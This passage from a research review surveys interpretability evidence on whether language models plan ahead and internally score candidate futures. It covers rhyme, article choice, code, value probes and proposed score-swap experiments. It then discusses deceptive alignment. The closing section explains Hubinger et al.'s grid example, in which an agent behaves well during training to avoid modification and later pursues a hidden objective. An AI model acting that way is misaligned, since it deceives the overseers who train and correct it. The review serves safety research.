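Maar and colleagues tested whether models plan a particular word, rather than only a rhyme sound, by steering them toward "light" or "night" at the line break. The two words rhyme, so a vector that carried only the sound could not favour one over the other. Steering changed the share of lines ending in the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. This suggests the larger model represents more than the sound. However, the vectors came from first lines written to suggest one of the two words,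 so they may carry a topic, such as darkness, that makes "night" more likely later without representing the word itself.

Gemma-3-27B can also rhyme without attending to the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to both the rhyme word and the line break, the model could no longer complete couplets well. When they blocked only one, it still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme, although the words before the rhyme led up to it best when both were available. So the line break is a planning site in the sense that changing it redirects the rhyme, but the rhyme word can partly replace it.

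### From "accountant" back to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen define planning more strictly, requiring the same representation to do both forward and backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". That alone is not backward planning, because the model would probably write "is" whatever the capital was.

The researchers first tested the definition on a task where the planned word comes right after the next word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an", because the planned word, "accountant", begins with a vowel. They wrote 458 such descriptions, 105 of which call for "an".

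All the Qwen3 models did well when the right article was "a", but the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", even when "an" was right. Performance on "an" improved with size and passed 80% in the model with 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then used transcoders to trace how Qwen3-14B chooses "an". At the word "is", features for accounting and "accountant" are active, although "accountant" hasn't appeared yet. They activate other features that raise the probability of "an". The features for the later word therefore influence the choice of the earlier one, as backward planning requires.

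To test whether the model relies on this chain, they took examples it had answered correctly and set the "accountant" features, or the corresponding features, to zero. This lowered the probability of "an". Where a model had wrongly favoured "a", they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which apparently have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

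These results could still have a simpler explanation. The "accountant" features might push the output directly towards "an" because their direction happens to resemble the one for "an". The model would then need no separate step for choosing an article.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features again while holding all other features at their normal values. Suppose, as an invented example, that the "accountant" features add 0.2 to the score of "an" directly and 1.5 through the features that promote "an". With the other features frozen, only the 0.2 remains. In the real experiment, zeroing the planning features did less damage than before, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of their useful influence therefore passes through other features.

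Another objection is that the model may have learned "an accountant" as a single phrase. The researchers answer it with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" because the number will be 1. A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit. Small models often wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb. The larger models did use it, and boosting the features for the number made "is" more likely.

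The mechanism does not extend to every similar case. In Spanish, the models had few features for the planned noun, and changing these had little effect on the choice between "el" and "la". In Chinese, a noun determines which measure word comes before it, much as English speakers say "a loaf of bread". In a test of only ten sentences, the researchers swapped the features for one planned noun with those for another, and the measure word changed as expected in up to 52% of cases. The researchers think models learn such planning separately for each kind of problem, starting with the common ones.

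Maar and colleagues report planning of articles in much smaller models. They steered the models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and the articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23. This is compatible with the small Qwen3 models' failure to write "an", because Maar and colleagues measured whether steering changes how often a model writes each article, whereas Hanna and Ameisen measured whether it chooses correctly without steering. Maar and colleagues also included two example answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", in their prompts and kept only questions that small models could answer.

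Their experiment is also weaker evidence that the planned noun determines the article, because every pair had one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an". The steering vector may therefore push directly towards the article as well as represent the noun, and the researchers ran no control that separates the two.

They did run a more informative check on Gemma-3-27B, using a question about how many keys were left. In one prompt whose correct answer was 3, steering made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and the number 1 in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote 1, so steering must have affected the number separately from the verb. But this was their most favourable kind of example, and across the test questions steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

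### The words before the rhyme

If a model plans a couplet backward from its final rhyme, the words of the second line should lead up to that rhyme. Maar and colleagues test for this by having the model regenerate the last word without seeing the first line. For example, if a model has written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", they ask it to finish only "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer contains a word to rhyme with, so if the model still tends to choose a word ending in "-ick", the wording of the line must favour that sound.

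To estimate how many endings would match by chance, the researchers counted how often the regenerated words belonged to rhyme sounds other than the line's own. Every model regenerated the right sound more often than this. The models regenerated the new sound from steered lines about as often as they regenerated the original sound from ordinary lines, so the steering must have changed more than the final word.

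Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they suppressed features for the original sound and strengthened features for another couplet's sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The researchers count this as forward planning, but a model that improvised by looking back at the first line could respond the same way, as with Maar and colleagues' steering.

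Next, they took the second lines that a model had written with and without steering and removed the last word from each. They gave the model both versions while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the words in the steered line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the steered version, but it was about equally likely to do so after either.

The circuit they found explains how a model can rhyme with little preparation. Near the end of the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which brings over the rhyme sound. When the researchers strengthened these features at the start of the second line, most models rhymed more than two words early. When they suppressed the features, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets the models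 had previously completed correctly.

Steering did change the words in between. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the steered lines began to differ from the originals earlier than random sampling would explain. The disagreement is about whether the changed words suit the new rhyme, and the two tests differ in how easily they could detect this.

Maar and colleagues hide the first line, so the wording of the second line is the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and the steering, which both indicate the rhyme, so the model may produce it after almost any wording. If the wording only slightly favors a rhyme, the effect could be detectable when the first line is hidden but not when it is kept.

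The regeneration test has the opposite weakness. It removes only the last word, so a model could pass by preparing a short phrase, such as "in the" before "night". Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such local planning in Qwen3-14B, where features promoting "night" are sometimes active before the model has written "in the night". When they used similar features to steer the model as it continued children's stories, the steered word appeared in a coherent sentence whose wording had adapted to it in only about 10% of outputs.

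Two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B also seem to work mostly over short distances. Maar and colleagues found that these heads attend to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but usually have a large effect only near its end. In four couplets, the researchers examined a point in the second line where steering changed the continuation, for example from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Changing only these two heads' output reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the next word.

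Ma and Rui counted only final rhymes, and their prompts fixed the first words of the second line, so a plan could not change those words. The 63% result for Gemma-3-27B shows that information at the line break influences the rhyme, but it doesn't show whether that information also shapes the words before the rhyme.

The evidence on Qwen3 still conflicts. Regeneration suggests that all the Qwen3 models prepare for their rhymes to some extent, while Hanna and Ameisen's test finds no clear preparation in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have run both tests on the same lines. One could compare the tests by hiding the first line, removing the last two, four or six words of the second, and measuring how early the second line's wording starts to favour the rhyme. Local planning should affect only the last few words, whereas a plan made at the line break could affect the whole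 line.

### Planning in computer code

Nainani and colleagues looked for planning features in Gemma-2-2B on short Python exercises, using two criteria. First, the feature must promote a token that the model will write later. Second, suppressing the feature must remove that later token from the output and change both the next token and at least one token in between.

They first tried the carrot couplet from the Claude study. Gemma-2-2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where they combined the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to". The researchers conclude that the model improvised, but they tested its use of particular words, so their result doesn't rule out some general preparation for a sound.

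The researchers examined 60 coding exercises that the model solves and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 fitted neither label clearly. In one exercise, the model has to sort pairs by their second item, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from 0. A feature promoting "1" is active before the model writes the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket without giving a rule, and its program failed.

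In another exercise, the model had to find the tetrahedral numbers, given by n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing a feature that promotes "2" made the model use an incorrect recursive method instead of the formula. But the earliest such feature was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, before the model had much chance to work out a formula. Suppressing it may instead have disrupted how the model processed the task. The researchers acknowledge that some features that meet both criteria also promote unrelated tokens.

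A third example is more convincing because its feature appears later in the network and just before the code begins. The task is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. In layer 17, a feature promotes "sort" before the model writes "digits", the name of the list it will sort. Without the feature, the model starts with a variable called "max_num" and never sorts the list.

Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 exercises that the instruction-tuned model solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that involved planning. The base model still had planning features, and in some failures they promoted a wrong token. The researchers therefore think that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. The comparison favours the tuned model because the researchers chose exercises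 that it could solve.

### Size and distance

Larger models in the same family usually show more planning. *What's the plan?* reports that measures of planning rise with size and instruction tuning. Hanna and Ameisen find that forward planning improves earlier than backward planning, which requires a model to learn which words should precede each planned word. They suggest that models learn this only after they have learned simpler ways to reduce their error.

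However, size does not determine whether a model uses the line break. Gemma-2-9B uses it, but Llama-3.1-70B, with almost eight times as many parameters, does not. In Gemma-3, the effect of patching at the line break rises from 0% in the 12-billion-parameter model to 67% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Ma and Rui do not establish which difference in architecture or training causes the change.

When a task requires several dependent steps and a model can't write them out, a larger model seems to plan only slightly further ahead than a small one. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained models to find paths through graphs without writing out intermediate steps. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024, learned to plan only two steps further ahead than a small eight-layer transformer. Larger size mainly helped models handle more branches at each step. When the models could write out their search,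 they solved problems requiring 20 steps of look-ahead after just 20 training updates.

Before a model starts to reason in writing, its activations also seem to contain little information about how long that reasoning will be. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes on the first activations of the written reasoning predicted its length poorly on most tasks. They did well on two tasks where this length depends on the length of the input, which the model can observe directly, but badly on a task where it depends on the path between two points in a graph.

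## Do language models score the futures they represent?

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote its line, but the researchers found no score attached to either word. Other studies have found numbers inside language models that behave like estimates of success. Most of these numbers reflect how well the model is currently doing, but to choose between two futures by score, a model would need an estimate for each.

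Suppose a model halfway through a math problem can continue with algebra or with trial and error. It reaches the right answer 80% of the time with algebra and 60% of the time with trial and error. In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking option a in state s, which here is the text so far. Q is 0.8 for algebra and 0.6 for trial and error. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of these Q values, weighted by how often the model takes each option. If it takes each half the time, V(s) is 0.7.

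A model that represents only the 0.7 has a fair estimate of its prospects but can't use it to choose between the two methods. A program outside the model could choose by having the model write the first step of each method, reading V after each step, and keeping the step with the higher V, much as a one-step search does with Leela's value head. An evaluator inside the model would need both values before the model writes either step.

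### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for V(s) in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and the user rates each attempt +1 or −1 until the assistant works out the criterion. In the next paragraph the assistant writes, one token meets the criterion. The researchers took Qwen's average activations after that token and subtracted the average before it. The value axis is the mean of these differences over all conversations.

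On 25 new criteria, the axis separated the tokens after that point from those before it with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a random case of one kind gets a higher reading than a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. An axis that only distinguished later words in a paragraph from earlier ones might also do well here, so the results from other settings matter more.

On 455 competition mathematics problems, readings taken just before the model answered "Do you think your answer is correct?" separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. This score measures agreement with the model's stated confidence, which may be mistaken. The reading also fell when the model began to backtrack, for instance by writing "Wait". On 225 programming problems, the reading was usually higher for correct code than for the same code with its lines shuffled or its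 variable names obscured. The difference was smaller between correct code and code with subtle bugs.

Jiang and colleagues also found that adding the axis to the activations made the model more likely to call its answer correct and less likely to backtrack, while subtracting it had the opposite effects. In programming problems, a higher value produced shorter solutions with fewer comments. The axis therefore influences whether the model continues or changes course. But the model could follow a rule such as "backtrack when the value is low" using only V(s), without estimating where any alternative leads.

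Jiang and colleagues also tested choices between options more directly. They listed several words in the prompt, asked the model to pick one, and steered the activations at one word along the value axis. This did not make the model choose that word more often. Steering along a second direction, found by contrasting whole paragraphs written before and after the first positive feedback, raised the word's selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that this second direction represents how good something is, while the value axis represents how confident the assistant is in what it is doing.

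The researchers also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word. The copies then chose it 88% of the time. When the researchers put each option into the assistant's answer and read the value axis there, the preferred word had the highest reading in only 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. If the model chose words by this reading, the two percentages should be much closer.

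### Predicting success before the answer

Even before a model starts to answer, its activations contain information about whether the answer will be right. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small two-layer network, called a probe, to predict this from one layer's activations. Training moved each prediction towards the prediction at the next token, and the last one towards the actual result. The researchers then removed the probe's least important inputs. Its accuracy hardly fell even when it used less than 1% of the layer's activations. They call the neurons that remained "value neurons".

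At the end of the prompt, these predictions are only modestly accurate. Across four models and two sets of questions, the probe's average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for a prediction from question length alone. For the smallest model, question length did better than the probe. After the model had written its answer, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model needs these neurons by setting 1% of one layer's activations to zero in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, where it normally scores 75.2%. The next-token neurons are those that matter most to a probe trained to predict the next token. The last column uses the neurons ranked most important by Wanda, a pruning method.

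| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The same intervention in layer 2 hardly changed accuracy on factual recall, which rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. The damage is therefore fairly specific to reasoning. However, reasoning answers are longer, so small errors have more time to accumulate, and the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations. Xu and colleagues mention this second possibility and call the evidence preliminary. Zeroing a neuron also removes any other information it carries. A more specific test would raise or lower the predicted value and check for a particular change in behaviour, as the steering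 experiments on the value axis did.

Xu and colleagues found a second small group of neurons that track changes in value from one paragraph to the next, and used them to guide a search. A program had the model write four versions of each next step and kept the one with the highest predicted improvement. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program picked a version at random. The signal can rank alternatives, but only after the model has written them, and an outside program has to compare the readings.

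Such a signal can also be used in training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduced POISE, a method that predicts a model's expected reward on a prompt. A linear probe takes as input the activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the model's reasoning, along with how uncertain the model was about its tokens. The probe was competitive with a separate language model trained to make the same prediction, and often more accurate.

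The training program uses the prediction as a baseline, as in the Sokoban network's training. If the baseline is 0.7, a correct answer counts as +0.3 and a wrong one as −0.7. To avoid biasing the training, the program has the model write two responses and takes the baseline for each from the other's activations.

Choi and colleagues read this signal but did not alter it inside the model. The training program uses it to improve later versions of the model, but it has not been shown to affect the answer the model is currently writing. It also could not rank two answers to the same prompt, because it estimates a single number for each prompt.

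### Preferences that already contain value

A model can prefer better options without a separate step that scores them. Consider an ideal policy that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for varying its choices, where the temperature T sets the size of the bonus. Its probability for option a is

π(a) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / T)

V(s) now includes the bonus, and equals T × log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T), summed over the options. In the mathematics example, with T = 0.1:

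V(s) = 0.1 × log(e⁸ + e⁶) ≈ 0.813

π(algebra) = exp((0.8 − 0.813)/0.1) ≈ 88%

π(trial and error) = exp((0.6 − 0.813)/0.1) ≈ 12%

Training could produce a network that computes 88% and 12% directly from this kind of problem, without ever computing 0.8 or 0.6. A researcher could still recover the difference in value from those percentages, because the logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, and multiplying it by T gives 0.2. A probe that reads relative values from a model's activations may therefore be detecting preferences the model has already formed.

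The formula also shows why V(s) is a poor explanation of why a model chose one method over another. If both methods become more reliable by the same amount, with Q rising to 0.9 and 0.7, V(s) rises to 0.913 but the probabilities stay at 88% and 12%. A model could represent V(s) perfectly and use it to decide how many comments to write, without V(s) affecting which method it picks.

Xu and colleagues cite this relation as a reason to expect value information inside a capable model, but their own experiment suggests that it fits real models only loosely. A similar formula applies to reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its starting version, and implies that training should raise a step's log probability in line with its reward. When a program used this rise to choose among the four versions of each step, accuracy averaged 63.5%, below the 66.1% from random picks.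 Language models also learn much of their behaviour from how often words occur in ordinary text, and the best word in a given context is not always a common one.

### Holding several continuations at once

An evaluator also needs alternatives to compare. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model keeps information about good continuations it does not write, which they call "branch awareness". They trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate nodes.

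The researchers compressed the model's activations from before it answered into a short code and measured how much the code revealed about each path. In problems where the model wrote one correct path, the code carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, where the model solved 60% of problems, the ratio was 1.45. Training the model to predict several tokens at once gave ratios of 6.3 on the shorter paths and 1.8 on the longer ones.

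These ratios are averages over many graphs, so they don't show that both paths were present with comparable strength in a single forward pass. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the unused path. Because both paths are correct, the task doesn't require a model to score one above the other, so it is unsuitable for detecting whether models compare values.

A more recent attempt to read unchosen futures found no clear signal. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave a language model small symbolic environments and trained a probe to recover the path that would have followed an action the model did not take. The probe was right on 2.0% of pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the chosen action reached 19.5%. In a later test, Sion built pairs of environments that differed in which unchosen option led onwards, but kept the representations of the options' labels identical.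 Accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. As Sion stresses, a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. But the study shows that a probe can easily seem to find an unchosen future, because with few options, knowing which one the model chose can be enough to work out the other by elimination.

### Values for options in the prompt

The evidence for separate values is better when the options already stand in the prompt. An early example comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it went left or right twice and then received a reward. Over 30 rounds, the model often learned the best route from the results recorded in its prompt. Some of its internal features correlated with the Q-values that a standard learning algorithm would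 assign to the actions, and others with the algorithm's error signal:

δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. The error δ is positive when an action turns out better than expected. Switching off the feature that best matched δ made the model play worse and less like the algorithm, which is causal evidence that the model uses something like an error signal to learn from past rounds. But Demircan and colleagues did not swap the values of left and right, and those values could summarise past rewards without the model representing what comes next.

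Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to changing the values themselves. They repeatedly showed Gemma-3-27B two tasks and let it choose which to complete. They calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of that task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87.

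They then put two tasks in the prompt. They added the probe's direction to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it from the activations over the other's. As the strength of this change went from −6% to +6% of the typical activation size, the probability that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The wording of both tasks stayed the same, so the experiment changed something like a score for each task without changing the options.

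Gilg and colleagues have some evidence that the direction means "this one is good", though it could still mean "do this one". When they instructed the model to play an evil character, the probe switched from favoring harmless tasks to favoring harmful ones, as the character's preferences would suggest. A probe on a separate text-reading model given the same conversation did not switch.

Another experiment separates the two readings more clearly by keeping the visible text the same and changing only the steering. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models describe visits to two places with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then reran the same text, adding a direction for pleasant or unpleasant states only while the model processed the passages about one zone. Afterwards, they turned the steering off and asked which zone the model would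 continue in. A pleasant direction made the model favour the steered zone, and an unpleasant one made it favour the other.

When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would prefer to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. If steering had only made the model more likely to answer with that label, it should have done so for both questions. The stored information therefore works like a rating that the model can use either to choose a zone or to avoid one.

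The effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Gemma-3-27B. Steering passages about another person's visit worked about as well as steering passages about the model's own, so the rating seems to attach to the zone. But Berg and Kaiser put the rating there themselves, so they show that a model can use a score attached to an option and leave open whether it computes such scores for futures of its own.

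### Swapping the scores

Researchers could settle the question by swapping the scores of two futures that the model represents but has not yet written. In the mathematics example, they would first have to find both methods in the activations from before the model starts on either. They would then need, for each method, a quantity that tracks how often it succeeds. They could measure the true success rates by making the model follow each method many times.

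To count as a score of possible futures, a quantity inside the model has to predict success better than the probability the model gives each token. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, a 2026 study of the long-run value of candidate next tokens, tests its readouts of value against the log probability of each token. A forecast of the model's behaviour would not be enough either, because a model may be likely to do something that has poor prospects. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports this kind of forecast in activations midway through a model's reasoning, which carry information about how likely various later behaviours are.

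Suppose the researchers find two perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂, along which the activations h hold the scores q₁ and q₂. The swap is then

h′ = h + (q₂ − q₁)u₁ + (q₁ − q₂)u₂

Everything else in h stays the same, so a probe should still find both methods there. If the model chooses by these scores as the ideal policy would, the probabilities should change from 88% and 12% to 12% and 88%. Setting both scores to their average should make each probability 50%, and raising both scores by the same amount should leave the probabilities unchanged. Asking for the worse method should reverse the model's choice, as in the experiment with the two zones.

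Two other studies include useful controls. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) swapped activations between questions that a model had answered with high or low confidence. It compared swaps across the two groups with swaps within each group to subtract the damage that any foreign activation causes. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the part of its steering direction that points directly at an answer. Steering at layer 79 then had almost no effect, while steering at layer 65 worked as before, so only the layer 65 effect is a good candidate for something that precedes the decision.

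The same study found that a signal a base model hardly used in its ordinary choices could still change those choices when the researchers amplified it. A successful swap should therefore use scores of a normal size.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on continuations that a language model has not yet written. Sion lists intervening on a candidate future among four kinds of evidence that researchers should collect, but did not attempt it. The closest published result is from Gilg and colleagues, who steered a model's task preferences. But their prompt supplied both options, and they added a fixed amount to each task instead of swapping the scores the model had given the two tasks.

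Even a language model's selection between two known answers is hard to control by intervening inside the model. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) found evidence of such selection in a Qwen base model answering questions about capitals, but none of the instruction-tuned models it studied passed its two-candidate test.

Scores are harder to test for futures the model has not yet written. Two tasks in a prompt occupy different tokens, so an experimenter can change the rating of one without touching the other. But a model may represent two planned words at the same token, and the experimenter must then find out which score belongs to which word. One number may also represent both a word and its strength, as with paths in the Sokoban network, in which case an experimenter could not swap the scores without changing the candidates.

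## What would an internal evaluator tell us about a network's goals?

If researchers could find the scores a network gives to possible futures and swap them, they would know what the network selects for in the cases they tested. People who study deceptive AI also want to know whether it would select for the same thing in situations that training never covered, and whether its developers intended that. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network might learn an objective its developers never chose, and might hide it.

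### From a learned search to a hidden aim

Training scores a network only on its outputs, using a training objective such as the reward in a game. If the network searches internally, that search also has an objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the mesa-objective. Training only ensures that pursuing the mesa-objective gives good results on the training data.

Suppose an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and the door is the only red object in every training maze. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward in training. In a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to the red object instead of the door.

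Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce a search at all. Training can supply P bits of optimization, roughly in proportion to its length, and the network faces N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of optimization itself costs f(x) bits of training. Training spreads the remainder over the N situations, so each one gets a total of

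(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, as an invented example, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With 5 kinds of situation, a network without any search (x = 0) gets 200 bits for each, and one that puts everything into search (x = 100) gets 100. With 100 kinds of situation, the first network gets only 10 bits for each, while the second still gets 100. Varied tasks therefore favour a learned search. Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy model and note that limited computation limits x. For the same reason, they expect a learned search to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results, as the Sokoban network does.

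They also describe how a network with the wrong objective might hide it. An agent moves on a small grid for five rounds. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the agent only after the first two rounds. If the agent goes to B at once, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, training leaves its objective unchanged and it can go to B in the last three rounds. An agent that knows this can therefore reach B most often by going to A until training ends.

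Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it. The network's objective must extend beyond the next weight update. The network must represent that training is selecting it for a particular objective. It must also predict that the threat of modification will end.

The steps of the argument differ in whether they need an explicit evaluator.

| Step | Is an explicit evaluator necessary? |
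|---|---|
| Training selects networks by their outputs | No |
| The network searches by an objective of its own | Yes, by definition |
| In new situations, it competently pursues something other than the training objective | No, learned rules could have the same effect |
| It behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own aim later | It needs some way to compare the two courses of action |

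The last step is hard to explain by learned rules alone, because training rewards good behaviour but never rewards a rule for misbehaving once training ends. In the grid example, the agent chooses to deceive by comparing the consequences of each option. A language model could make that comparison in written reasoning, one option at a time, without an evaluator inside a single forward pass.

For the third step, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the "behavioral objective", the objective an ideal observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, but it only restates how the bottle cap behaves. They assume a system that searches will behave as if it had a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

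### Replacing the target of a search

Developers might also be able to correct an explicit objective. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes to "just retarget the search". Researchers would find the network's search process and its internal concept of what they want, such as the user's intention. They would then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

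If this worked, the network's objective would be the one its developers had chosen. They would still have to choose well, and Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong objective could be disastrous. He also expects developers would have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search is still forming.

The proposal requires much more than an evaluator. The network must have a usable concept of the new target, and its search must be able to work towards any target it receives. The target must also be separate from the rest of the search.

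No network in the experiments is known to have this structure. In the Sokoban network, editing the channels that mark the targets might send a box to another square, but it would change only the network's record of where the targets are. Researchers have found no separate part of the network that represents the goal of pushing boxes onto targets. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B's task preferences, they changed the rating of options already in the prompt, whereas a retargeted search would have to find ways to reach a new goal.

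In the discussion of Wentworth's proposal, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems that matter will contain such a search. A network cannot evaluate every possible plan. If it evaluates ten plans, or even a million, and picks the best, most of the work of finding a good plan is in proposing the candidates. A new target would change how the network ranks the plans, but it might still propose the same ones.

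Wentworth replied that the rules for proposing plans need not depend on one goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a useful guide to any destination. He also argued that a replaceable target is useful to the network itself, because solving a problem in parts requires a new search target for each part. Researchers would replace only the outermost target. Shah accepted that a network could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a network, but he still expected real systems to be more specialised.

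Another participant pointed to Stockfish, whose search could in principle serve any aim. If someone wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, its rules for judging who is winning would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. It would pursue the new aim poorly until someone built new rules.

Jenner expects something similar of Leela. In an online post about the study he did with colleagues, he wrote that any search in Leela would be specific to chess, would probably be full of rules of thumb, and might not represent the aim of winning anywhere. The researchers did not look for a search with a replaceable target, but he thinks Leela is quite unlikely to have one.

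### Goals as parts or as descriptions

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject what they call goal realism, the view that a system's goal is a distinct thing inside it that explains its behaviour. They favour goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many rules that different contexts activate, and that people may find it convenient to summarise the resulting behaviour as a goal.

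One of their arguments is that a general engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and could not take full advantage of the regularities in its task. They therefore expect training to produce specialised networks without a separate slot for a goal. Wentworth's point about subproblems is a partial answer, since the flexibility might outweigh these disadvantages in a network that often needs new subgoals.

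They also argue that even an explicit evaluator may not reveal a system's goals. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the odds that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest odds. This system would pass the tests for having several candidates, scoring them, and choosing based on the scores.

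The planner's behaviour still depends heavily on the language model. Suppose the language model generates ten plans (N = 10) and produces one extreme plan once in a million attempts. The chance that this plan is among the ten the classifier scores is about 1 in 100,000, so the planner will mostly pick the safest-looking of ten ordinary operations.

If N is enormous, Belrose and Pope expect the planner to find plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They do not expect it to find a plan for blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery, because training on ordinary medical records would not teach the classifier to give such a plan an extreme score. The example is persuasive about a narrow classifier. An evaluator that could accurately predict lawsuits from any plan, including blackmail, would be more worrying,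 and the example gives no reason to think one is impossible.

Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming AI was the main target of Belrose and Pope's essay, replied under it that explicit goals do help explain what people do. For example, someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and represent the ticket as a way of getting there. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weak, descriptive sense. But he said models would have goals in a stronger sense if they reasoned about how to achieve represented goals, as people do.

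Matthew Barnett thought the dispute made little difference to the risk, since people will deliberately build AI systems that pursue goals, and some of those goals will be unintended. Belrose replied that the essay did not deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. The essay mainly opposed the counting argument, and its attack on goal realism was a fallback in case readers accepted some version of that argument.

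David Mathers separated two questions that the essay treats as one. The first is whether some physical state in a system represents its goal, so that changing the state would change the behaviour. The second is whether that state has one exact meaning. Particular neurons might make a frog snap at flies even if nothing determines whether they represent flies or small black dots. Experiments on neural networks can address the first question without answering the second. A researcher might find the number that determines which of two plans a network chooses and still not know whether that number measures success, confidence or something that merely correlated with success in training.

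### Counting possible goals

According to the counting argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer than an honest network, because many different goals would lead a capable network to scheme and only a few would make it perform well honestly. Belrose and Pope object that, by the same reasoning, networks should merely memorise their training data. There are 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. A network trained on 992 of them could answer the others in almost any way, and nearly all of those ways are wrong, yet networks do learn to add.

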